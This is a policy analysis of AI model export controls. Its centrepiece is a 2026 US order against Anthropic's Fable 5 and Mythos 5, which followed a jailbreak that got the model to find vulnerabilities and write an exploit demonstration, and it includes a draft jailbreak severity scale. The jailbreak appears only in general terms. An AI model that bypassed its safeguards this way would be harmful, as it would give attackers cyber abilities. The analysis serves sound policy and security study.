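| Test | Dangerous models it can miss | How a developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{26}$ training operations | Efficient general models and small specialised ones | Use better training methods, or distil a larger model |
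| Two trillion parameters | Smaller models trained on more or better data | Build the model just below the limit |
| Global top ten | Capable models just outside the rankings | Avoid public evaluations |
| Comparison with the largest open model | Closed models that are better than the open one but took less training | Wait for someone to publish a larger model |

Of these, the parameter count is the easiest to evade, because a developer chooses it before training and can build a strong model with 1.9 trillion parameters. The computing threshold is harder to avoid, since a developer that trains less usually gets a weaker model. But training methods improve, so the same amount of computing produces a more capable model each year. A fixed threshold therefore lets through increasingly capable models, even as it covers more models because developers spend more on training.

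A ranking adjusts to this progress but has no fixed connection to danger. Suppose that 15 models in the world can break into a well-defended company network. If one of them is a Chinese model that ranks twelfth on every list and falls below both size thresholds, it would need no licence under the general entry. Three years earlier, perhaps no model could have done this, but the top ten would still have counted as leading. A model can also drop out of the top ten because foreign competitors improve, which would free its weights for export even though they are just as useful to an attacker as before.

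Size and rank would be easier to defend as ways of choosing which models to test, which is how the EU's AI Act uses its size threshold. Officials could then require an export licence only if the tests showed that a model was dangerous. This would spare large harmless models, but officials would still need another way to find small dangerous ones.

### Weapons risk or commercial advantage?

Governments rarely have only one reason for an export control. BIS gives weapons and cyberattacks as reasons for the November rule, but also "algorithmic theft". It also now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk that they end up elsewhere. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments. Gayed, who writes for investors, thinks this exemption gives American cloud companies an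 advantage over foreign competitors. But BIS may find American companies easier to supervise, in which case the exemption would also serve security.

China's ministry emphasises security, warning that criminals or hostile groups could use AI-generated malicious code against critical infrastructure. It says the revision is not aimed at any country. Security is a believable reason for the bans on malicious code and pathogen technology, but ChinaTalk reads the entries for leading models, chip design and computing clusters mainly as protection for intellectual property. It also notes that Xi Jinping has described such protection as part of national security.

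The ministry says it will remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced, which supports ChinaTalk's reading. That policy is reasonable for a trade secret, which loses its value when competitors have something better. But a model that can help someone make a weapon can still do so after it has fallen behind the leading models.

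## What happened when the United States put two AI models under export control?

In June 2026, the US government put two AI models under export control by name rather than by a threshold of size or rank. The order followed a report that researchers at Amazon had bypassed some of the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The order lasted 18 days and ended after Anthropic trained a filter against the technique in the report. For the first two weeks, no customer could use either model, including Americans in the United States, to whom the order did not apply. No court has decided whether the order was lawful, because the government withdrew it first.

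### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders on Tuesday 9 June. It had told the government about the launch several times and met no objection, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Within two days of the launch, Amazon researchers had used a jailbreak to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

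Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, but stressed that the cyber abilities of all the leading models worried him, including other developers' models. By Friday morning, at least five other companies had also called senior officials.

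Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. At 5:21 that afternoon, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, quotes the letter's central demand that Anthropic obtain a licence before exporting, re-exporting or transferring either model, including through deemed exports. In practice, no foreign national anywhere could use the models without the government's permission. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance. Within hours, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone but left older ones, such as Claude Opus 4.8, available.

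The order was an is-informed letter, a notice to a single company under the rules of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department had used such letters fairly regularly to stop American companies from sending chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, but the department had never used one to cover every foreigner.

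### Two accounts of the risk

The next day, David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, gave the administration's account, saying the jailbreak bypassed the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, he added that the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and imposed the control "reluctantly" after Amodei declined. Administration officials said in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. If so, anyone who learned the workaround could use Fable 5 to get the cyber abilities of Mythos 5.

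Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), calling the flaws minor and previously known and saying that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. When the company later tested this, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 all identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit.

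If those tests are right, the jailbreak gave an attacker no uplift on these flaws. The comparison with Kimi K2.7 is especially important because neither Anthropic nor the Commerce Department could have taken that model away from people who had already downloaded it.

Anthropic had support from an outside expert, Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and had seen a copy of Amazon's findings. In Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), she described the issue as defensive security work that involved no mass exploitation of the model. Other people familiar with Amazon's concerns said the concerns centred on Fable's ability to write proofs of concept, the kind of help that Saebo's security experts had found hardest to classify as safe or risky.

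Part of the disagreement was that Anthropic tested what the jailbreak had produced, while the administration was worried about what else it could produce. If a weak model can find the same flaws, they were easy to find, but the jailbreak might still have worked on harder ones. A better test would apply the jailbreak to software that Mythos 5 can break into but Opus 4.8 cannot. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its published account doesn't include such a test. The administration has published no evidence for its stronger claim. Anthropic's account therefore has better public support, though most of that support comes from Anthropic itself, which had an interest in getting its product back.

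The two sides also disagree about how Anthropic behaved. An official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" in responding had led to the controls. A source close to Anthropic replied that officials gave no details in their first call and asked the company to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes, and that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything. Relations were already poor because the government had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist earlier in the year after a dispute over military uses of its models.

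Officials also told Fox Business that Anthropic could have avoided the controls by engaging more seriously. If that is true, the order depended partly on how much the government trusted the developer. The government might have handled another company with an equally capable model and an equally weak safeguard by phone, without sending a letter.

### Why Anthropic could not block only foreigners

The letter required a licence to send the models abroad or to release them to a foreign national anywhere, including inside the United States. Anthropic might have been able to block most users abroad, because a provider can often guess a user's country from an internet address. But the letter also covered foreign nationals in the United States, such as a Canadian working in Boston, and an internet address does not reveal citizenship. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in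 real time.

Checking each person who logs in would not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide, notes that many requests come through an API, from tools that companies have built or bought, and from automated software agents. A company that makes hospital booking software, for example, might have a code-review tool that sends every employee's work to Fable 5 through one company account. Anthropic would see that account but not the Canadian programmer who submitted the code. The company would have had to check its own staff and contractors, and find out which of its other tools used the model.

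Identity checks would also have made many errors. Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of people had access to the model. Suppose that 50 million of them were foreign nationals and that a check identified 99.9 per cent of those (both figures are invented). It would still have missed 50,000 people, and Anthropic would have risked a penalty for each.

Even a perfect check would have been a poor way to prevent misuse. It would have allowed an American criminal to use the models while blocking a Canadian who wanted to repair a hospital's software. It would also have blocked many of Anthropic's researchers, since the order covered the company's foreign staff. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Alan Rozenshtein (2026) warned that restricting employees this way could bar some of the people needed to fix the problem.

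### A list of users, then a filter on answers

Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. He had decided that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* first reported. An annex named the organisations, which Anthropic described as US bodies that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the exemption included the organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, and that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 remained under export control.

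Mythos 5 came back first, although it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5. The government knew who would be using Mythos 5, while Fable 5 was for the public and relied on the classifiers that the jailbreak had called into question. The exemption also dropped nationality as the test for the listed organisations. A Canadian engineer at a listed power company could now use the model, while an American engineer at an unlisted one still could not, because Anthropic was not allowed to serve the unlisted company's foreign staff and could not quickly separate them from their American colleagues.

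Meanwhile, Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier that blocks the technique described in Amazon's report in more than 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic says the answers that still get through may be too vague to help an attacker. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

Requests blocked by the new filter still went to Opus 4.8, which in Anthropic's own tests could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. Those tests suggest that the filter did almost nothing to limit an attacker. It was useful mainly if the technique could also have unlocked something more dangerous.

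Anthropic reports that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic has represented them fairly, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards whose failure had led to the order. That would mean the order punished a single flaw in otherwise strong safeguards rather than weak protection overall.

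On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. In a post quoted by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic no longer needed a licence for Mythos 5 either, but it kept coordinating with the government before giving more partners access. It also promised officials earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for government testing. Some analysts criticised the reversal as opaque, according to MeriTalk's summary of a Congressional Research Service report.

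The order barred every foreigner from using the model, even for translation and spreadsheets, whereas the remedy withheld one kind of answer from all users. Anthropic did not have to make the underlying model less capable, so the government in effect accepted that a model with Mythos-level abilities could serve customers worldwide if its filters were good enough.

The filter's boundary did not last long either. In September, Fable 5.1 began finding vulnerabilities for any user, and much of what Amazon's researchers had needed a jailbreak to get in June no longer required one.

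### Four measures of a jailbreak

Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the lack of an agreed way to rate the severity of jailbreaks. Developers did not know which findings to fix first, and governments did not know when to act. Anthropic and other companies are drafting a severity scale with four measures. The table's last column applies these measures to the June jailbreak, based on public accounts.

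| Measure | Low score | High score | The June jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools, including weaker models, can do the same | It significantly speeds up even experts | Low on Anthropic's tests, high if it opened Mythos 5's full abilities |
| Breadth | It works only for narrow targets | The same technique works for many targets or kinds of attack | Narrow on Anthropic's account, broad on the administration's |
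| Ease of weaponization | An attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try | Neither side has published figures |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is widely known and available online | Higher if six companies really did find a workaround |

The first two measures describe what an attacker gains, and the other two describe how soon the jailbreak could cause real harm. If the capability gain is zero, an attacker could use the weaker tool instead, so how easy or well known the jailbreak is doesn't matter. A scale that added the four scores could still rate such a jailbreak as fairly serious. Multiplying them would avoid this.

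An agreed scale might have shortened the dispute in June, because both sides would have had to say which scores they disagreed about. It would not have settled the first score by itself, because someone would still have had to choose the comparison tools and run the test. A developer has an interest in finding that its rivals' models can do the same thing.

### The two powers behind the letter

Law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), describes the two legal powers Lutnick relied on. One comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that an export-control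 expert told Reuters the department had never used this power before.

The other power, in the EAR, lets BIS require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that somebody will divert an item to military intelligence in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities give this fear a factual basis. But the rule covers only a short list of countries, while Lutnick's order covered people from all countries, including close allies.

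A Chinese intelligence agency could easily evade a ban limited to a few countries, because it would be unlikely to open an account under its own name. The department could make this point in defense of its order. But the agency could also open an account in the name of an American living in the United States, and the order did not restrict such accounts.

On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked about the procedure. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), cites a requirement that departments consult each other and the public be notified before the government identifies an emerging technology for control. They also asked whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and whether the department had tested them all against the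 same standard.

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, answered some of this at a House hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he testified that other departments had not conducted a review and that the law did not require one, because is-informed letters follow a different process from licence applications. His answer addresses the power in the EAR better than the power in the statute, which the members had asked about.

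Kessler also denied that Jassy had prompted the order. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, whose researchers had praised the safeguards, according to Anthropic. An evaluation of the model with its safeguards off could easily have been more alarming, but the department has not published one.

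### Is access to a model an export?

The order assumed that letting a foreigner use a hosted model counts as exporting it. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things such an order might control.

| What the order controls | Whom it affects | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | People who handle the weights, mainly the developer's foreign staff | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
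| Particular answers | Anyone who receives an answer containing controlled technology | Officials must identify the controlled item that the answer helps to develop or use |
| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | BIS has long treated remote use as a service rather than an export |

Weights fit export law best, since they are a file that someone can send or copy. BIS already had an entry for the weights of some models but had promised not to enforce it. However, an order about weights would not have affected a subscriber in Toronto, and Lutnick's order named the models themselves.

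It is unclear whether a whole model is "technology" in the legal sense. The statute defines technology as information necessary for the development, production or use of an item, and the EAR replace "necessary" with the narrower "required". Mayer Brown notes that the order identified no item for which the Anthropic models were necessary or required. The EAR definition includes the word "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996 and plainly did not refer to AI.

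This matters most for people inside the United States, because the deemed-export rule covers only technology and source code. If a finished model is only software in a form that a computer runs, showing it to a Canadian in Boston would not be a deemed export, though sending it abroad could still be an export.

A "release" also has to reveal something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access is not one. A Fable 5 user gets answers to her prompts but never sees the weights, architecture or source code, so the essay calls it a stretch to say that Anthropic has released the model to her.

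BIS's earlier advice on cloud services is consistent with this. In a 2009 opinion quoted by the software trade group BSA (2023), BIS advised that the sale of computing power is outside the EAR because the provider ships nothing to the user. In a second opinion, BIS allowed cloud companies to employ foreign administrators without deemed-export licences. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) adds that BIS left open what would happen if a provider released controlled technology to other foreign nationals. The third opinion (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2014) concerned customers who use an application in the cloud without downloading it. Mayer Brown reads the three opinions as a consistent view that remote use is not an export unless technology or source code is transferred.

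The opinions fit AI imperfectly because customers who rent processors bring their own programs and data, whereas Anthropic's model writes the answer. The opinions are therefore good evidence that using Fable 5 does not export the model, but much weaker evidence on whether a particular answer could itself be an export.

### Distillation and single answers

The government could argue that access to a model amounts to release because a customer who asks enough questions can extract much of what the weights contain. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of using this technique, called distillation, to copy its models.

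The *Harvard Law Review* essay replies with an analogy from ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, which people mostly cannot. Someone with the object code can work back towards the source, though it is slow and difficult, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code. The essay argues that access to a model likewise should not count as a controlled release just because distillation is possible.

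The analogy has a weakness, because distillation may be far more practical than reverse engineering a large program. But the argument from distillation is also narrower than the government would need, because it applies only to customers who send enormous numbers of questions. A Canadian programmer who asks 30 a day is not copying the model, and a limit on volume or a classifier that detects distillation would deal with the high-volume customers.

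Rozenshtein suggests treating single answers as technology. If an answer contains information necessary to develop or use an EAR-controlled item, such as certain equipment or software for cyberattacks, then sending it to a foreigner could be an export. This avoids the problem of release, because the user sees the answer. It would also match how harm occurs, since an attacker who can get the model to write a working exploit does not need the weights.

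But Lutnick did not order this, and he named no category of answer or controlled item. A ban on all use to prevent dangerous answers that had not yet been written comes close to controlling the "potential access" that BIS had said was not a release. Rozenshtein thinks a blanket ban would have to be justified as prevention, on the grounds that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop such answers. The legal question then depends on the same disputed facts about the jailbreak.

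An order limited to particular answers would have required Anthropic to block only those answers for foreigners. Because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, it would probably have blocked those answers for everyone, which is roughly what the new classifier did.

### A bill in Congress and a case without a ruling

Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would settle part of this. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). Two senators, a Republican and a Democrat, had introduced a companion bill in December 2025. They say in *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (Office of Sen. McCormick, 2025) that the 2018 statute does not explicitly address remote access. Congress had still not passed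 the bill in November, when BIS issued its rule on renting advanced chips.

The bill would let BIS regulate a foreign person's remote use of a controlled item over a network. The Commerce Secretary would first have to decide that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Opponents of the June order took the bill as a sign that BIS lacked this power, since Congress would otherwise have no need to grant it. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes write a law to confirm a power that an agency may already have.

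If the US House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* had been in force in June, it would have removed most of the argument about release. Lutnick would still have had to show that the models were items under the statute. The bill does not separate dangerous uses from harmless ones, so if one use of a model posed a serious risk, the Secretary could restrict foreign access to the whole model.

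A customer challenged the June order in court before Congress had acted. Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers based in Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June in *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reports the company's claim that losing Fable 5 had done it "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm because it would permanently lose ground to competitors. That claim is weakened by the fact that Anthropic had switched the model off for everyone, including Legion's American competitors.

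Legion argued that the order went beyond the government's powers under the 2018 statute. It also argued that the model and its answers were "informational materials", a category in which the government may not restrict trade under a separate law, the one behind most American economic sanctions. The government had not relied on that law in its letter, so this argument would mainly have prevented it from using the law as an alternative justification.

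The court never ruled on either point. Legion dropped its claims within days of the withdrawal, according to *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 7 July 2026). Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, had said he was suing partly because the government might do the same to another company, such as OpenAI. On 17 July, S&P Global published Kessler's answer to a congressman who doubted that the government could make the next developer cooperate with the voluntary testing framework. Kessler said companies now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they stay outside the framework.

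## What do earlier controls on software show?

The order on Anthropic's models was legally new, but governments had been trying to restrict software for decades. The three American disputes most similar to the one over AI concerned encryption programs, tools for breaking into computers, and files for 3D-printing guns.

Copies spread in all three cases, but the United States handled each control differently. It gave up most of its control on encryption in 2000. It took eight years to adopt a control on intrusion tools, which negotiators had narrowed by then. It still requires a licence to post certain gun files online, although copies continue to circulate.

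### Encryption as a munition

Encryption turns a message into text that only someone with the right key can read. For a long time, it was used mainly by governments and armies. The State Department licensed encryption software for export under the same rules as missiles, to protect the United States' ability to eavesdrop. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit appeals court quoted a State Department official who warned that encryption could hide military messages and the plans of terrorists and drug smugglers.

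By the 1990s, companies wanted encryption for banking and shopping over the internet. Officials separated permitted from restricted products mainly by the length of the key. American browsers therefore came in a domestic version with 128-bit keys and an export version with 40-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try, so the domestic version took more guesses by a factor of

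$$2^{128-40} = 2^{88} \approx 3 \times 10^{26}.$$

Encryption key length is easy to measure, like the 400 MHz in BIS's example of a controlled product. It distinguished strong products from weak ones but could not show whether a use was harmful, because a bank and a drug smuggler want equally strong encryption.

Copying soon undermined the control. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program for encrypting email, and copies quickly reached other countries. Federal investigators considered for about three years whether he had broken export law, then closed the case in 1996 without charging him. The code also left the country in print. MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995, and in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a newer version and built a working program from it.

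President Clinton moved control of civilian encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department in December 1996, but the new rules were still strict. Posting encryption software on the internet counted as an export unless the poster took precautions against foreign access. Printed code was exempt, although the government reserved the right to restrict pages that a scanner could easily read.

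The Commerce Department also denied encryption software several exceptions that applied to other software, including one for products already available from foreign sources. Exporters therefore could not use that exception to argue that a licence requirement achieved nothing because foreigners already had the same product. That argument is close to the argument from marginal risk.

### Two professors and their source code

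As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein invented an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in a mathematical paper, in source code, and in English instructions for writing the program. The State Department told him he needed a licence to export any of the three, and gave up its claim over the paper only after he sued.

In May 1999, a Ninth Circuit panel ruled two to one for Bernstein. The majority reasoned that programmers write source code for people to read as well as for computers to run, so a licence requirement restrains speech before publication. They also objected to how much discretion officials had. The department could refuse a licence whenever an export might conflict with national security or foreign policy interests. If an application was referred to the President, there was no deadline for deciding it, and no court could review the final decision.

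The ruling lasted only a few months. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the court withdrew the ruling after agreeing to rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules before the rehearing. The best-known decision that code is speech is therefore not binding precedent.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed textbook chapter containing such code, but that an electronic copy would need a licence if it contained controlled software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. The judges added that national security can outweigh that protection. To restrict code on those grounds, the government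 must show that the harm it wants to prevent is real and that its rule will reduce that harm in a "direct and material way". They sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the encryption rules passed this test.

Existing copies of a program make controls on it less effective, and under that test they also weaken the government's legal case. If a program is already on thousands of foreign computers, the government will struggle to show that stopping one more professor from posting it reduces any harm.

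The two decisions probably would not protect a model's weights as expression. The Ninth Circuit did not treat all software as expression, according to *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a summary by Columbia University's Global Freedom of Expression. People do not learn ideas by reading billions of numbers, so weights look more like object code than source code. A developer could reply that researchers study weights and share them to communicate results, and the encryption cases do not settle that argument.

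### Why the government retreated

Under the rules of January 2000, American companies could sell encryption products with keys of any length to most foreign customers after a technical review. Programmers could post source code for anyone to download if they notified the government.

The lawsuits explain part of this retreat. Bernstein had won twice in the district court and once on appeal, and the White House announced the new policy four months after the appeal ruling. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) predicted that the ruling, if it survived, would force the administration and Congress to reconsider their whole approach to encryption. But Junger had lost in his district court, and the new rules went beyond the source code covered by the judges' reasoning in Bernstein's case. They also freed finished commercial products, which no court had ordered.

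Commercial pressure and foreign supply probably explain more of the change for finished products. American companies couldn't freely sell strong encryption abroad. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The two causes are hard to separate because foreign competition hurts an exporter only if customers want the product.

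Foreign availability alone did not end US export controls on encryption. The encryption program PGP had been available abroad since 1991, yet the government kept the controls for most of the decade. Officials gave them up once online commerce had made them expensive to keep, years after the controls had lost much of their effect.

The government also kept some controls on encryption. According to the current text on eCFR, published encryption software remains subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) unless its source code is also public and meets further conditions. Companies must still classify and report some encryption products. The government therefore still learned about some releases after it stopped trying to prevent most of them.

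### Defining an attack tool

In 2013, the Wassenaar states added tools for breaking into computers to their dual-use list. Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014), in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement’s Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items*, describe the purpose as protecting activists and dissidents from government surveillance. The negotiators first defined *intrusion software* as software designed or modified to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections. It must also either extract or change data, or make another program run instructions from outside.

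F-Secure, an antivirus company, pointed out that ordinary malware fits this definition. If intrusion software itself had been controlled, a victim could have needed a licence to send a sample to an antivirus company abroad. The negotiators avoided this by leaving intrusion software off the list and instead listing the systems and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with it, such as the console a police force uses to run its spyware.

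However, the negotiators also listed the technology required to develop intrusion software. A researcher could therefore need a licence to explain to a foreign colleague how to write an exploit, even though the finished exploit was not on the list.

BIS proposed American rules in *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, published in the Federal Register in May 2015. Exporters would have needed a licence for every country except Canada. The proposal covered penetration-testing products and companies' unpublished research on vulnerabilities. Officials would normally have refused a licence for anything that supported *zero-day* exploits, which use flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about. BIS said it did not know what impact the rule would have and asked companies whether it would harm their legitimate research.

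The proposed rule received almost 300 comments. Many commenters thought that its entries were far too broad, that the licences would burden ordinary defensive work, and that the control on technology could cripple research. Sergey Bratus, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, had explained part of the problem in Engadget's *Weaponizing code* (2015). "Exploits are proofs of vulnerabilities," he said, and he could not claim that a flaw exists without a working exploit. *Why changes to Wassenaar make* (2015), a security blog post, warned that the controls could stop researchers from sharing attack tools they had found on compromised machines.

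Later that year, Bratus (2015) made a more general objection in *The Wassenaar Arrangement’s intent fallacy*. The negotiators had tried to describe a dangerous capability without referring to anyone's intent, and he argued that this approach fails for software. Saebo's team's experience supports him, since trained experts often graded the same proof of concept differently.

### From the tool to the owner's permission

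BIS dropped its proposal, and American negotiators went back to the other Wassenaar states. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) describes the three changes they obtained in 2017:

1. The entries for hardware and software now refer to "command and control" of intrusion software, which is narrower than operating or communicating with it.
2. The control on technology no longer applies to *vulnerability disclosure* or *cyber incident response*, which mean sharing information with the people responsible for fixing a flaw or dealing with an attack.
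3. The software entry excludes tools that only install updates, provided that each update runs with the permission of the system's owner or administrator.

The third change was necessary because an automatic updater, like an attacker, sends new instructions to somebody else's computer. The negotiators could not easily distinguish the two by function, so they distinguished them by whether the sender had permission.

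BIS then adopted the narrowed control, with an exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE). The control took effect in March 2022, years after similar controls in the EU. The table lists the main cases.

| Recipient or use | Can the exporter use ACE? |
|---|---|
| Most countries | Yes |
| Government bodies in listed countries of concern | No, apart from some incident work with Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan |
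| Private customers in countries such as China and Russia | Only for disclosing flaws, responding to incidents, or supplying certain tools to banks, insurers, medical institutions and American subsidiaries |
| Countries such as Iran and North Korea | No |
| Use on a system without its owner's or administrator's permission, if the exporter knows or has reason to know | No, wherever the recipient is |

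The control in the last row distinguishes the hospital programmer's authorised penetration test from the theft of patient records, even if the code is identical. It also covers ordinary cybercrime, which BIS's end-use controls on weapons programmes do not. But it applies only to items already on the list, and only if the exporter has reason to suspect the customer.

Exporters and officials disagreed about how much the exception helps. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021), a law firm's note, says the exception depends so much on the facts of each deal that it would be useful for only a narrow set of exports. BIS expected about 170 extra licence applications a year, costing $2,520 in paperwork. The cost estimate includes half an hour to fill in each application but no time to find out whether one is needed, so it is surely too low. But BIS received only 12 comments on the 2021 rule,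 which suggests that the changes had met many of the earlier objections.

Some researchers still wanted a wider exclusion because they often share information about flaws before anyone is working to fix a particular one. BIS refused in its 2022 final rule, replying that much of this sharing was never controlled. It also extended the ban on unauthorised use to the more generous exception for encryption products. Otherwise, an exporter could have added an encryption function to an attack tool and sold it under that exception.

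None of this applies to published software, so free attack frameworks such as Metasploit remain outside the control. Leaks weaken the control further. In July 2015, while BIS was collecting comments, an intruder posted about 400 gigabytes of files from Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company, including source code. Criminals were using some of the company's exploits within days. The control can still restrict the commercial spyware trade, in which a known company sells, installs and maintains a system for a known customer.

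A general-purpose model that writes exploits arguably generates intrusion software, but the entry probably does not cover it because its developer did not specially design it for that purpose. A model fine-tuned only to write exploits would fit the entry much better, and a vendor that sold one privately might need a licence. The 2017 changes suggest that any new entry for such models should exclude defensive work from the start and refer to whether the system's owner gave permission. An entry based on the model's abilities would cover the same defenders who objected in 2015.

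### Gun files that stay controlled after publication

In 2013 Defense Distributed, a group in Texas, posted files for 3D printing a mostly plastic pistol. People downloaded them more than 100,000 times in about two days. The State Department then demanded that the group take the files down, claiming that posting them might be an unlicensed export of technical data under the ITAR. Copies remained on file-sharing sites.

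Defense Distributed sued in 2015, arguing, much as Bernstein had, that the government was restraining its speech. An appeals court declined to suspend the restriction while the case continued. In 2018 the government settled and agreed to allow publication, but several states sued and a federal judge in Seattle blocked it.

In January 2020, the government moved many firearms from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's. Posting the gun files would then have freed them from control under the ordinary exclusion for published software. BIS added a special clause to prevent this, citing national security and foreign policy. The states won an order that delayed the transfer of the files, but the Ninth Circuit later ruled that Congress had barred courts from reviewing the decision, and the clause took effect for these files on 26 May 2021. International Trade Insights' *After 9th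 Circuit Mandate BIS Formally Assumes Jurisdiction Over 3D Printed Firearms* (2021) explains that BIS has since treated posting them as a release to every country, which requires a licence.

The clause covers only electronic files posted on the internet that a machine can use directly to make a firearm, or the frame or receiver that forms its core. It does not cover a history of gunsmithing, a printed drawing or the 3D printer itself. Officials can restrict this specific help with making weapons without restricting the technology that enables it, because the file is separate from the printer and has hardly any other use.

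This narrowness probably helped the control survive. Banks and online shops needed strong encryption, but few companies need to post ready-to-print gun files, so the restriction costs the economy little. The litigation also ended on procedural grounds, which left the free-speech argument undecided.

The clause's survival does not show that it keeps the files from people who want them. It cannot remove copies already in circulation, and it can do little about foreigners who post their own designs. A designer in Germany released the FGC-9, a largely 3D-printed carbine, in 2020, and rebel fighters in Myanmar have since obtained it. The clause may keep such files off large American websites, which would make them harder for casual users to find, but there are no good figures on how many people it stops.

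### Where AI models differ

The comparison with these programs depends on how a model is supplied.

| | PGP | Gun file | Open-weight frontier model | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could make it | One good programmer | A skilled hobbyist | A company with very large computing resources | The same |
| What a user needs | A home computer | A 3D printer and some other parts | Many advanced chips, owned or rented | An account |
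| Who can withdraw it | Nobody, once copied | Nobody, once copied | Nobody, once copied | The provider |
| Can a rule single out the restricted function? | Yes, encryption is the program's purpose | Yes, the file makes a gun | Not reliably | Partly, by blocking answers |

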